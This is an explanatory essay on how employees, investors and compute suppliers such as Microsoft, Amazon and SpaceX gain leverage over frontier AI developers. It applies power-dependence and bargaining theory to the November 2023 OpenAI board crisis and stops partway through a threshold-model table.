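# How employees, investors and compute suppliers constrain frontier AI companies

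## Whom does a frontier AI company depend on, and when does dependence give them leverage?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training such a model takes researchers and engineers who know how to do it, capital to pay for the work long before the model earns anything, and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to very large companies with their own cash and data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to get both from outsiders.

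Anyone who supplies one of these inputs can threaten to stop. Leverage is the ability to change a company's decision through the power to withhold something it needs. A supplier's leverage depends on what would stop without the input and how fast the company could find a replacement, and both differ a good deal among people, money and chips.

### What stops if a supplier leaves

A cut in compute harms a developer fastest, because it needs chips both to train its next model and to answer customers with its current one. Lost compute is slow to replace, since large data centres take years to build and other companies have already booked much of the existing capacity. The scale of Anthropic's needs became public in October 2026, when the company filed to list its shares. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company also plans to set up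 its own data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from deals that are not yet firm. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counted $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry termination rights.

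Anthropic's most exposed computing capacity is what it rents from SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the two SpaceX agreements come to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can give notice on the first from January 2027. Anthropic could then lose that capacity by early April, before the long-term capacity meant to replace it arrives. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion at the scale of mid-2026. Anthropic could easily afford that, but it could not easily buy chips to cover the months before the replacement capacity arrives.

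An investor who refuses to put in more money affects a company more slowly, because the company can carry on until it has spent its cash. The refusal stops the next expansion first and the daily work much later. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, so no single investor could stop much there this year. But Anthropic would need investors again if its sales later fell. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay its cloud bills while its customers can leave at any time.

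OpenAI looks more dependent. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) describes continuing losses, large compute obligations and an agreement that gives Microsoft a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) treats the company's lack of debt and capital spending of only $46 million in a quarter as a reason for suspicion. Such low spending by a business of that size suggests that other firms own most of the data centres it uses. OpenAI too has filed to go public, at a valuation of $852 billion according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A stock-market listing lets a company raise money from many more investors, which weakens the leverage of any one large backer.

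If a frontier AI company's researchers walked out, its existing models would keep running and customers would keep paying at first, but work on the next model and repairs to the current one would stall. The company can replace most individuals within months, but a whole team takes with it a lot of unwritten knowledge about why the training system is built the way it is and what has already failed. A few people also matter individually. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that Anthropic lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks it discloses to investors. Staff are also the hardest input to secure by contract, because employees can generally quit at will, while investors can't take back money already paid in and most cloud contracts run for years.

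A frontier AI company can depend on one supplier for both compute and capital. Amazon sells compute to Anthropic and also owns part of the company. The investment firm InterCapital puts Amazon's April 2026 commitment at up to $25 billion of new equity, on top of an earlier $8 billion. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would damage its own investment and lose one of its largest customers.

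### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out the general idea behind these cases. "X has power" is an empty statement, argued Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, until one says over whom, because power belongs to a relation between two parties and never to one of them alone. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

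P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B cares about what A controls and the harder it is for B to find and switch to another source. Emerson gives the example of an employee, who depends less on an employer when they can easily move to another job.

A group's leverage over a developer depends largely on how hard the group is to replace. A developer could not operate for long without payroll clerks, but it could hire new ones in a week, so the clerks have little power over it. Emerson made the same point by asking whether baseball teams prize pitchers because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find.

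Dependence usually runs both ways, as it does between Amazon and Anthropic. Two parties may have strong power over each other even if they are equally dependent, because what Emerson called a power advantage is only the difference between their dependences. He also treated power as a potential that becomes visible only when one side makes a demand the other dislikes. This makes leverage hard to measure. If a company expects its staff to revolt over a decision, it may never make that decision, and outsiders will see no dispute.

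Emerson argued that unequal relations tend to change, and he derived four ways they can move back towards balance. The weaker party can stop wanting what the stronger one controls, or find another source of it. It can give the stronger party more reason to stay, through status or money. Or it can join with others in the same position, so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn. Anthropic is seeking another source of compute by planning its own data centres. Share grants give sought-after researchers a reason to stay, and Emerson noted that a group's most valued members depend on it least and leave first. Staff form a coalition when they walk out together or credibly threaten to.

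Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) applied this reasoning to whole organisations in *The External Control of Organizations*, treating the concentration and availability of resources as basic components of outside control over a firm. They also described how managers respond to that control. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, arrange these tactics by how much freedom a company gives up. It gives up the least by keeping several suppliers or growing large. Alliances and minority investments bind it more, a board seat for the supplier's representative more still, and a merger the most. The deals between AI developers and cloud companies fall in the middle of that range.

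The evidence for the theory is mixed. Davis and Cobb point out that the early studies of mergers and board seats compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for a particular firm. By the 1990s, companies rarely gave board seats to major suppliers. The theory is much more useful for listing a developer's options than for predicting which one it will choose.

### A formula for the bargain

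Emerson's account gives the direction of an effect without its size. Bargaining theory puts numbers on it, at the price of some strong assumptions. Suppose a company is worth V with its research team and F without it. F is the company's fallback. The team could get o by going elsewhere, and o is its outside option. Staying together creates a surplus of V − F − o over what the two sides would have apart. If they split that surplus evenly, the team receives its outside option plus half the surplus:

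o + (V − F − o)/2 = (V − F + o)/2

This holds only if V − F exceeds o. Otherwise the team is worth more elsewhere than it adds to the company, so they part ways.

Take V = 100, F = 30 and o = 40. The surplus is 30, so the team gets 40 + 15 = 55 and the company keeps 45. If a rival then raises its offer until o = 60, the team gets 65 without doing any better work. A weaker fallback for the company has the same effect on the team's share:

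| Case | V | F | o | Surplus | Team gets | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Better outside offer | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Weaker fallback | 100 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 35 |

The last two rows pay the team equally but are not equally stable. With a surplus of only 10, a slightly better outside offer or a small misjudgement on either side could end the relationship. (Automation of research changes both F and V, which is why it matters to staff leverage.)

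*Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993) finds the same result for a single employee, whose wage is half the sum of their contribution and the outside wage. The model assumes that the company cannot train a replacement before the work is due. If it can, F is higher and the team's share is lower.

A more serious doubt is that the formula counts a better outside offer, o, in the team's favour even if the team would never take it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued in *An outside option experiment* that an outside option should not affect the deal unless the bargainer would really take it, and their experiment supported this prediction well against the conventional one. On that view, the two sides split V − F = 70 evenly, at 35 each, and an outside offer acts only as a floor. The team then gets 40 in the first case and 60 in the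 second, instead of 55 and 65, and an offer of 20 would gain it nothing. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) found in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* that the behaviour of real bargainers largely refuted game theory's exact predictions, although differences in behaviour did go in the predicted direction. So the formula is a safer guide to the direction of a change's effect than to its size.

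### From pay to policy

The team doesn't have to take all 55 in money. It could accept 45 in pay and a policy that costs the company 10, such as a delayed product launch or a ban on some kind of customer. The company keeps 45 either way, and the team is better off with the policy if its members value it at more than 10.

A threat to quit works only if the company believes the team would leave. Suppose the team earns 45, could earn 40 elsewhere, and threatens to quit over a launch. If the company thinks the researchers don't object to the launch enough to give up 5, it can ignore them. An outside offer of 60 would make the threat believable even if they had no objection, because they would gain by leaving. A threat over policy is therefore believable only if the researchers care enough to take a loss or have an offer good enough that they wouldn't take one. OpenAI's staff had an offer of jobs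 at Microsoft when they threatened to leave in November 2023.

A group also has to act together. Suppose the team consists of two researchers who could each earn 20 elsewhere, and the company is worth 30 with neither, 80 with one and 100 with both. The totals are the same as before, but if only one researcher leaves, the company loses just 20 in value because the other covers most of the work. If each bargains separately, Stole and Zwiebel's method gives them 25 each, or 50 in all, compared with 55 if they bargain as a pair. The result reverses when the researchers need each other. If the company is worth 50 with one and 100 with both, separate bargaining gives them 30 each, or 60 in all, because losing either one would halve the company's value.

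A departure also gives the remaining employees more bargaining power. Wolinsky (1996), in *A Theory of the Firm with Non-Binding Employment Contracts*, included this effect in the definition of an employee's bargaining power. In the first version of the example, one researcher's departure raises the other's pay from 25 to 35.

*Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* proves that the step-by-step game in Stole and Zwiebel (1996), *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, does not produce the payoffs they claimed. The same paper provides a different bargaining procedure that does produce them under mild restrictions, so the figures above still hold, but for a different reason.

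At a large developer, colleagues can probably cover for most employees who leave. One resignation changes little, but a few hundred at once could change a great deal, so an employee's threat to quit carries weight only to the extent that colleagues are expected to follow. Staff will find it harder to act together over policy than over pay, because a raise goes to the person who bargained for it, while a delayed launch benefits everyone who wanted the delay, including those who kept quiet and risked nothing.

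### Leverage and formal authority

Leverage is separate from formal authority, meaning the decision-making rights that come from a company's charter, votes and contracts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows how much the two can differ. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The founders' single special share will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Other employees will receive shares that vote only on certain limited matters. The holders of the company's non-voting stock are primarily "strategic business partners", so a supplier whose machines run the whole business may have no vote.

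Formal rights affect leverage. A notice period sets how soon a supplier can leave, and a vote can strengthen a threat. Mowshowitz, for example, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. But authority has limits that leverage lacks. In Emerson's example, a university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time but would lose the faculty's support by ordering the lecturer to polish the dean's car. A board's authority is limited in a similar way, since it can dismiss a chief executive but cannot make the staff stay afterwards.

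Authority also comes with duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. An engineer with a rival's offer has no such duty, nor does an investor deciding whether to put in more money. SpaceX has a competing AI business to consider when it decides whether to renew Anthropic's compute agreement. Emerson deliberately left purpose out of his definition of power. He observed that someone who depends on another person for affection may follow that person into crime. Researchers can threaten to quit to stop a dangerous release or to protect the value of their shares, and in November 2023 OpenAI's staff used that threat to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee the company.

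## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

The board that OpenAI's staff defeated governed a charity. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shares. Its certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), permanently dedicates its property to charitable purposes and bars directors and other private persons from taking any of its income. Such a charity can accept donations but cannot sell ownership stakes, which became a problem once OpenAI's research began to need billions of dollars.

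### A company under a charity

In March 2019, OpenAI announced its leaders' solution, a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit that could give investors and employees a financial stake (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

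The nonprofit's board controlled the company. All investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of its mission and principles, ahead of their own returns, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI highlighted this in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

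Microsoft invested on similar terms. By November 2023 it had pledged up to $13 billion and owned a minority stake in the capped-profit business, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. Investors who disliked the board's decisions could complain, sue or refuse to put in more money, but they could not vote out a director.

Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, only the nonprofit's "members" could elect or remove directors, and the only members were the directors themselves, so nobody outside the board could do either. A majority of the directors could remove a colleague at any time, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting or giving notice.

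Ordinary board decisions were harder to make in secret. A special board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and the board could act without a meeting only if every director agreed in writing. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was himself a director, so the others could not have dismissed him by either method without his knowledge. But a majority could first use the members' rule to remove him and any ally from the board, and the remaining directors could then dismiss him as chief executive by unanimous written agreement. The 2017 bylaws allow no more than seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in 2019, so it may have changed some of these rules by 2023.

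By the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors, because three had left earlier in the year and had not been replaced. The remaining insiders were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A removal now took four votes instead of the five needed with nine directors, so the three outsiders could act if Sutskever joined them.

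### From the dismissal to the return

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman to ask for a meeting the next day, according to Brockman's account, reported by Tech Brew (2023). The board also contacted Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and chose her as the next chief executive, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023).

Altman joined a video call at noon on Friday 17 November and found every director there except Brockman. They told him they were firing him and the news would soon be public. Within half an hour they had told Brockman that he was off the board too, but that they wanted him to stay on as president. OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time. CNN (2023) reported that Microsoft had heard only minutes earlier.

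In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for the dismissal. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered its ability to do its job. The directors gave no example, but they noted that most of them were independent and that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

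Brockman resigned that evening in a message that Gizmodo reproduced: "Based on today's news, I quit." Three senior researchers also left. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) named the most prominent, director of research Jakub Pachocki. The others were Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. Sutskever defended the decision at an all-staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

On Saturday 18 November the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees in a memo that Altman's dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new AI company to investors, according to press reports that Fortune (2023) collected.

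Talks about bringing Altman back had also begun. He wanted the board replaced, and the directors' resignation became the sticking point. By one account, they agreed in principle to step down and then let a deadline pass. On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate in person. Murati, Lightcap and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, all pressed for a new board. Murati, whom the directors had appointed chief executive two days earlier, planned to rehire Altman and Brockman.

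That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. PYMNTS reported that one of his main aims was to investigate the process behind Altman's removal, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust". He also denied that the directors had acted over any specific disagreement about safety, and said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*).

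When the talks broke down, Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group and promised to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Dozens of staff said they were resigning.

By the morning of Monday 20 November, employees were circulating a letter to the board. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the full text. In most of it, the signatories attacked the directors' competence. They complained that the board had never supplied written evidence for its allegations despite many requests, had negotiated in bad faith, and had replaced Murati against the company's interests. They also wrote that the directors had told management that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

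That last remark, if the letter reports it accurately, alarmed people whose jobs and shares depended on the company. It was easier to justify from OpenAI's own documents. The directors were responsible for a charitable purpose, and investors and employees had all signed papers accepting that they could lose everything they held because of it. The letter, by contrast, treats the mission and the company as one thing that the board had "undermined".

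The staff set three conditions:

- All current directors had to resign.
- The board had to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor was a former Salesforce executive, and Hurd was one of the directors who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.
- The board had to reinstate Altman and Brockman.

The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had a position for everyone. Two sentences later, they wrote more firmly that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their conditions, though signing did not oblige anyone to leave.

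About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The most often cited final count is 745 of about 770 employees, or 97%. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 by the end of the day.

Sutskever had arranged the call on which the board fired Altman, but three days later he signed the letter asking for Altman to return and for Sutskever himself to resign. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions and had never intended to harm OpenAI. According to The Irish Times, staff had pressed him hard over the weekend to change sides.

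The board kept its formal power after Sutskever's reversal. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining directors, enough to pass any ordinary decision, and no rule allowed employees or investors to remove them. The staff could get what they wanted only if these three agreed, and at first they refused. The Irish Times reported that the three directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit.

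Late on Monday a vice-president, Anna Makanju, told employees that "intense discussions" to unify the company were under way and would resume in the morning. Late on Tuesday 21 November, according to Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023), OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. The crisis was over by Wednesday 22 November. The three directors gave way to a threat that the staff never had to carry out, while Microsoft and other investors also pressed for Altman's return.

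### What the settlement changed

The staff got most of what they had asked for, but not all of it:

| Demand in the letter | Settlement in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers |
| Altman and Brockman reinstated | Both got their jobs back, but neither got back his seat on the board |

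The last row lists a real concession by Altman. He had been one of six directors and now had no vote on the board of three that oversaw him. One of the three, D'Angelo, had voted to fire him. Altman also agreed to an investigation of the events that led to his dismissal.

Altman and Taylor set out the rest of the terms in messages to staff. Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor had already rejoined, and Altman told staff that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

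Neither the staff nor the investors gained any right to choose directors. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and its board still had the power to dismiss the chief executive. What had changed was who held that power, and anyone who held it now knew what had happened to the last directors to use it. (OpenAI restructured later, and investors had a large part in that.)

### The investigation and Altman's return to the board

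The committee in charge of the investigation consisted of Taylor and Summers. They interviewed several law firms and retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and its reasons. It found that the board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or what the company had told investors and customers. The directors had believed that firing Altman would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. They had acted in a hurry, without warning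 key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The second phrase means only that the board was not forced to remove him, which falls short of an acquittal. A board that can dismiss a chief executive without cause doesn't need conduct that leaves it no choice. The finding is compatible with the directors having made either a defensible decision badly or a poor but lawful one. It is unclear from the published summary which view WilmerHale held, or whether Altman had misled the board.

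The two directors who commissioned the review both joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back, and they decided what to publish. The New Yorker later reported that OpenAI never released a written report, which many employees and executives had expected. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputed this. These are good reasons to be cautious about the summary. However, the committee confirmed that the old board's statement was accurate, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to clear Altman.

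After the review, the board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman rejoined the board less than four months after the settlement had kept him off it, but Brockman did not get his seat back at that point. Three new directors joined with Altman: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. A nonprofit board bound to OpenAI's original mission still controlled the company, as Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted.

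### Why the board acted

The directors had explained so little that outsiders guessed at their reasons. In the first days, Meyer mentioned two of the popular theories, that the board objected to Altman's secretive plan for an AI chip company and that he and Sutskever disagreed about how fast OpenAI could safely move. Others suspected that a research breakthrough had frightened someone. The people involved have since given a different account, first in interviews and then under oath.

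In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She said he had also given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Toner, two executives had complained to the board of "psychological abuse" and had brought screenshots and other documents as evidence of lying and manipulation. She added that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

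This can be reconciled with the statements by Lightcap, Shear and WilmerHale that the dismissal was not about safety. Toner complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, and they needed to be able to trust him about safety, among other subjects. A part-time board learns most of what it knows about a company from the chief executive. If it stops believing him, it can no longer oversee the company, including its work on safety, even if it has no objection to any particular product.

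In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on internal documents from the time. They described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request, containing internal messages, documents and photographs with notes. The compilers alleged that Altman had misled senior managers and the board, particularly about safety. Tech Brew reported that the journalists also had more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took at OpenAI before he left and co-founded Anthropic. Together, the memos amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

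Employees complained in November 2023 that the board had never given them written evidence. The dossier shows that the directors had a good deal of it. They chose not to share it with the people who were deciding whether to sign the staff letter.

More came out a month later, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman of betraying its charitable purpose. Toner said in video testimony that no single incident had led to the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as describing a "pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and his "resistance of board oversight". She said it had started when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns.

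Sutskever confirmed this. He testified that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns for roughly a year before the dismissal. In similar recorded testimony, Murati said that Altman had at times deceived her and others, and described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

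Altman rejected this picture of himself, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." According to Quartz (2026), he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise, and said the directors had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had not been candid with them. WilmerHale supported him on the procedure, finding that the old board did not let him answer the allegations before it fired him.

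None of the witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the decision, and by 2026 Sutskever, like Amodei, had started a company that competes with OpenAI. The memo and the dossier are harder to dismiss as hindsight because they predate the crisis. They are good evidence of what the directors had read and believed, but weaker evidence that every allegation was true, because Altman had no chance to reply at the time.

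Sutskever testified that he changed sides and signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He did not say that he had come to trust Altman again or that the memo was wrong. Murati signed it too. At least two of the 745 people who called for Altman's return had serious doubts about his honesty, so signing did not necessarily mean thinking the board was mistaken about him.

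## Why did the OpenAI board give way?

Helen Toner, one of the three directors who held out until the Tuesday night, later testified about why they gave way. She said Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). According to Toner, the offer made the staff's threat to leave much more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

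Her answer makes sense given what the directors stood to lose. The outside directors owned no shares and had reportedly called even the company's destruction consistent with the mission. If OpenAI's researchers had scattered among a dozen employers, the work would have slowed, and directors who didn't trust Altman with it might have accepted that. Microsoft's offer made that much less likely, because the researchers could now continue their work together under Altman, inside a company that no charity controlled. If the directors had held out, they would have lost their authority over the work without slowing it much.

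Text messages from the night of Sunday 19 November also suggest that a walkout alone did not frighten the directors much. Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep Altman's "hand" off AGI (artificial general intelligence). *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 messages between the two over 14 hours. However, Murati was describing directors who were in the middle of a negotiation and had good reason to look unmoved.

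These messages became public through Musk's lawsuit, and his lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his case. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Microsoft helped OpenAI's leaders betray the charity, as he alleged.

### How Microsoft made its offer credible

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, started on the offer the morning after the dismissal, texting Altman at 7:42 on Saturday that he had "one idea". By 8:25 that evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which the company could register as soon as the state office opened on Monday. The news site GeekWire found the exchange in court documents. So when Altman negotiated with the board on Sunday, he knew he had somewhere to take the staff. He texted Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement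 D'Angelo was proposing, and that they needed to prepare "plan b".

Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports a figure of up to $29 billion from Nadella's trial testimony. Either sum is about twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had pledged to OpenAI. But Nadella called hiring the team "definitely not my preferred thing", and Microsoft would not have to pay if the offer persuaded the board to give way.

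Nadella testified that he made the offer to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company or joining Google or xAI, Courthouse News reported. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Both statements may well be true, but the directors faced the same choice whatever his motives were.

Few other companies could have made such an offer believable. Microsoft already ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and its investments had bought it OpenAI's know-how and a licence to use and sell the technology, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial. During the crisis Nadella told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "the data, IP rights, and all the capability" (quoted in Windows Central). He later testified that he had only meant to reassure people who were asking whether everything would crumble. But researchers thinking of leaving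 could also take the remark as a reason to choose Microsoft, where they could probably have picked up much of their old work. At Google or xAI they would have had to start again with unfamiliar systems.

Microsoft's control of compute therefore mattered mainly because it strengthened the job offer. Microsoft is not known to have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power. On 19 November, Nadella (2023) said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. A cut-off would also have hurt Microsoft, which had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to OpenAI. Nadella told the court that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire.

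Microsoft also had a contractual right that narrowed the board's options. An internal OpenAI memo from 2019 gave investors in the capped-profit company a say over "Major Decisions", including any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the money, so it had an effective veto over these decisions, though not over the choice of chief executive. According to Toner's testimony, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic during the crisis and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*). Amodei turned them down, but even if he had agreed, Microsoft could probably have blocked the merger.

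### Investors and the share sale

The other investors had much less to threaten the board with, because they had no quick way to hurt the company. McCauley testified that she had joined a board "structured to resist pressure from investors", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, and the directors consulted none of them before firing Altman. According to press reports at the time, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global pushed for his return. Their lobbying probably affected who replaced the directors more than whether the directors left. Bret Taylor, who became chair, was reportedly on a list of candidates that investors had drawn up.

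Investors had a stronger influence on the staff, because they were about to buy employees' shares. Thrive was leading a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors buy shares from a private company's employees. The price valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The company had been worth $29 billion in April 2023, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*, so each share was about to sell for roughly three times its April value.

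The share sale was weeks from completion when the board fired Altman. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that, by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. The sale resumed once Altman returned, and Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it could total $1 billion or more. Divided among 770 employees, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each. The true average was lower because former staff and other investors could sell too. Holdings were also uneven, with a few early employees owning far more than most.

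A simplified example shows what the sale and the Microsoft offer did to one employee's choice. All the numbers are invented. Suppose she earns $1 million a year wherever she works, and her OpenAI shares are worth $3 million if the sale goes ahead. If the board stays and the sale collapses, they are worth $1 million. If she quits for an ordinary job, she loses them all. Microsoft, however, would make up $2 million of the loss. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what she gets if the board refuses to give way:

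| Situation | If she leaves | If she stays | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Microsoft offer, sale safe | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| No Microsoft offer, sale lost | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Microsoft offer, sale safe | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Microsoft offer, sale lost | 3 | 2 | +1 |

If money were all that mattered to her, she would carry out a threat to quit only in the last row. The offer raised what she would gain by leaving, and the collapse of the sale lowered what she would give up, but neither was enough alone. If continuing to work with Altman and the colleagues who followed him were also worth $1.5 million to her, she would leave in every row except the first.

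If the board gave way, an employee with $3 million in shares to sell would keep her job and get the full amount whether or not she had signed the letter. One signature among hundreds hardly changes the outcome, so a purely selfish employee could have left the signing to others. The share sale gave the staff a large common interest in Altman's return, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them signed.

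### From 500 signatures to 745

The board gave way partly because employees watched one another. As colleagues leave, the shares of anyone who stays lose value and the work gets harder. A job at Microsoft also becomes more attractive because the old team will be there. In the example, the employee would lose nothing by quitting, even without Microsoft's offer, if so many people left that her OpenAI shares became worthless.

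The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of process in 1978. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a collective action before that person will. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would riot alone, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to start. The two crowds have almost identical attitudes, but an observer who saw only the results would think they were completely different.

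Press counts of the signatures on Monday 20 November rose from about 500 to 650, then to more than 700 and finally to 745 of about 770. The following made-up thresholds would produce those totals:

| Employees | Signatures they need to see first | Total after they sign |
|---|---|---|
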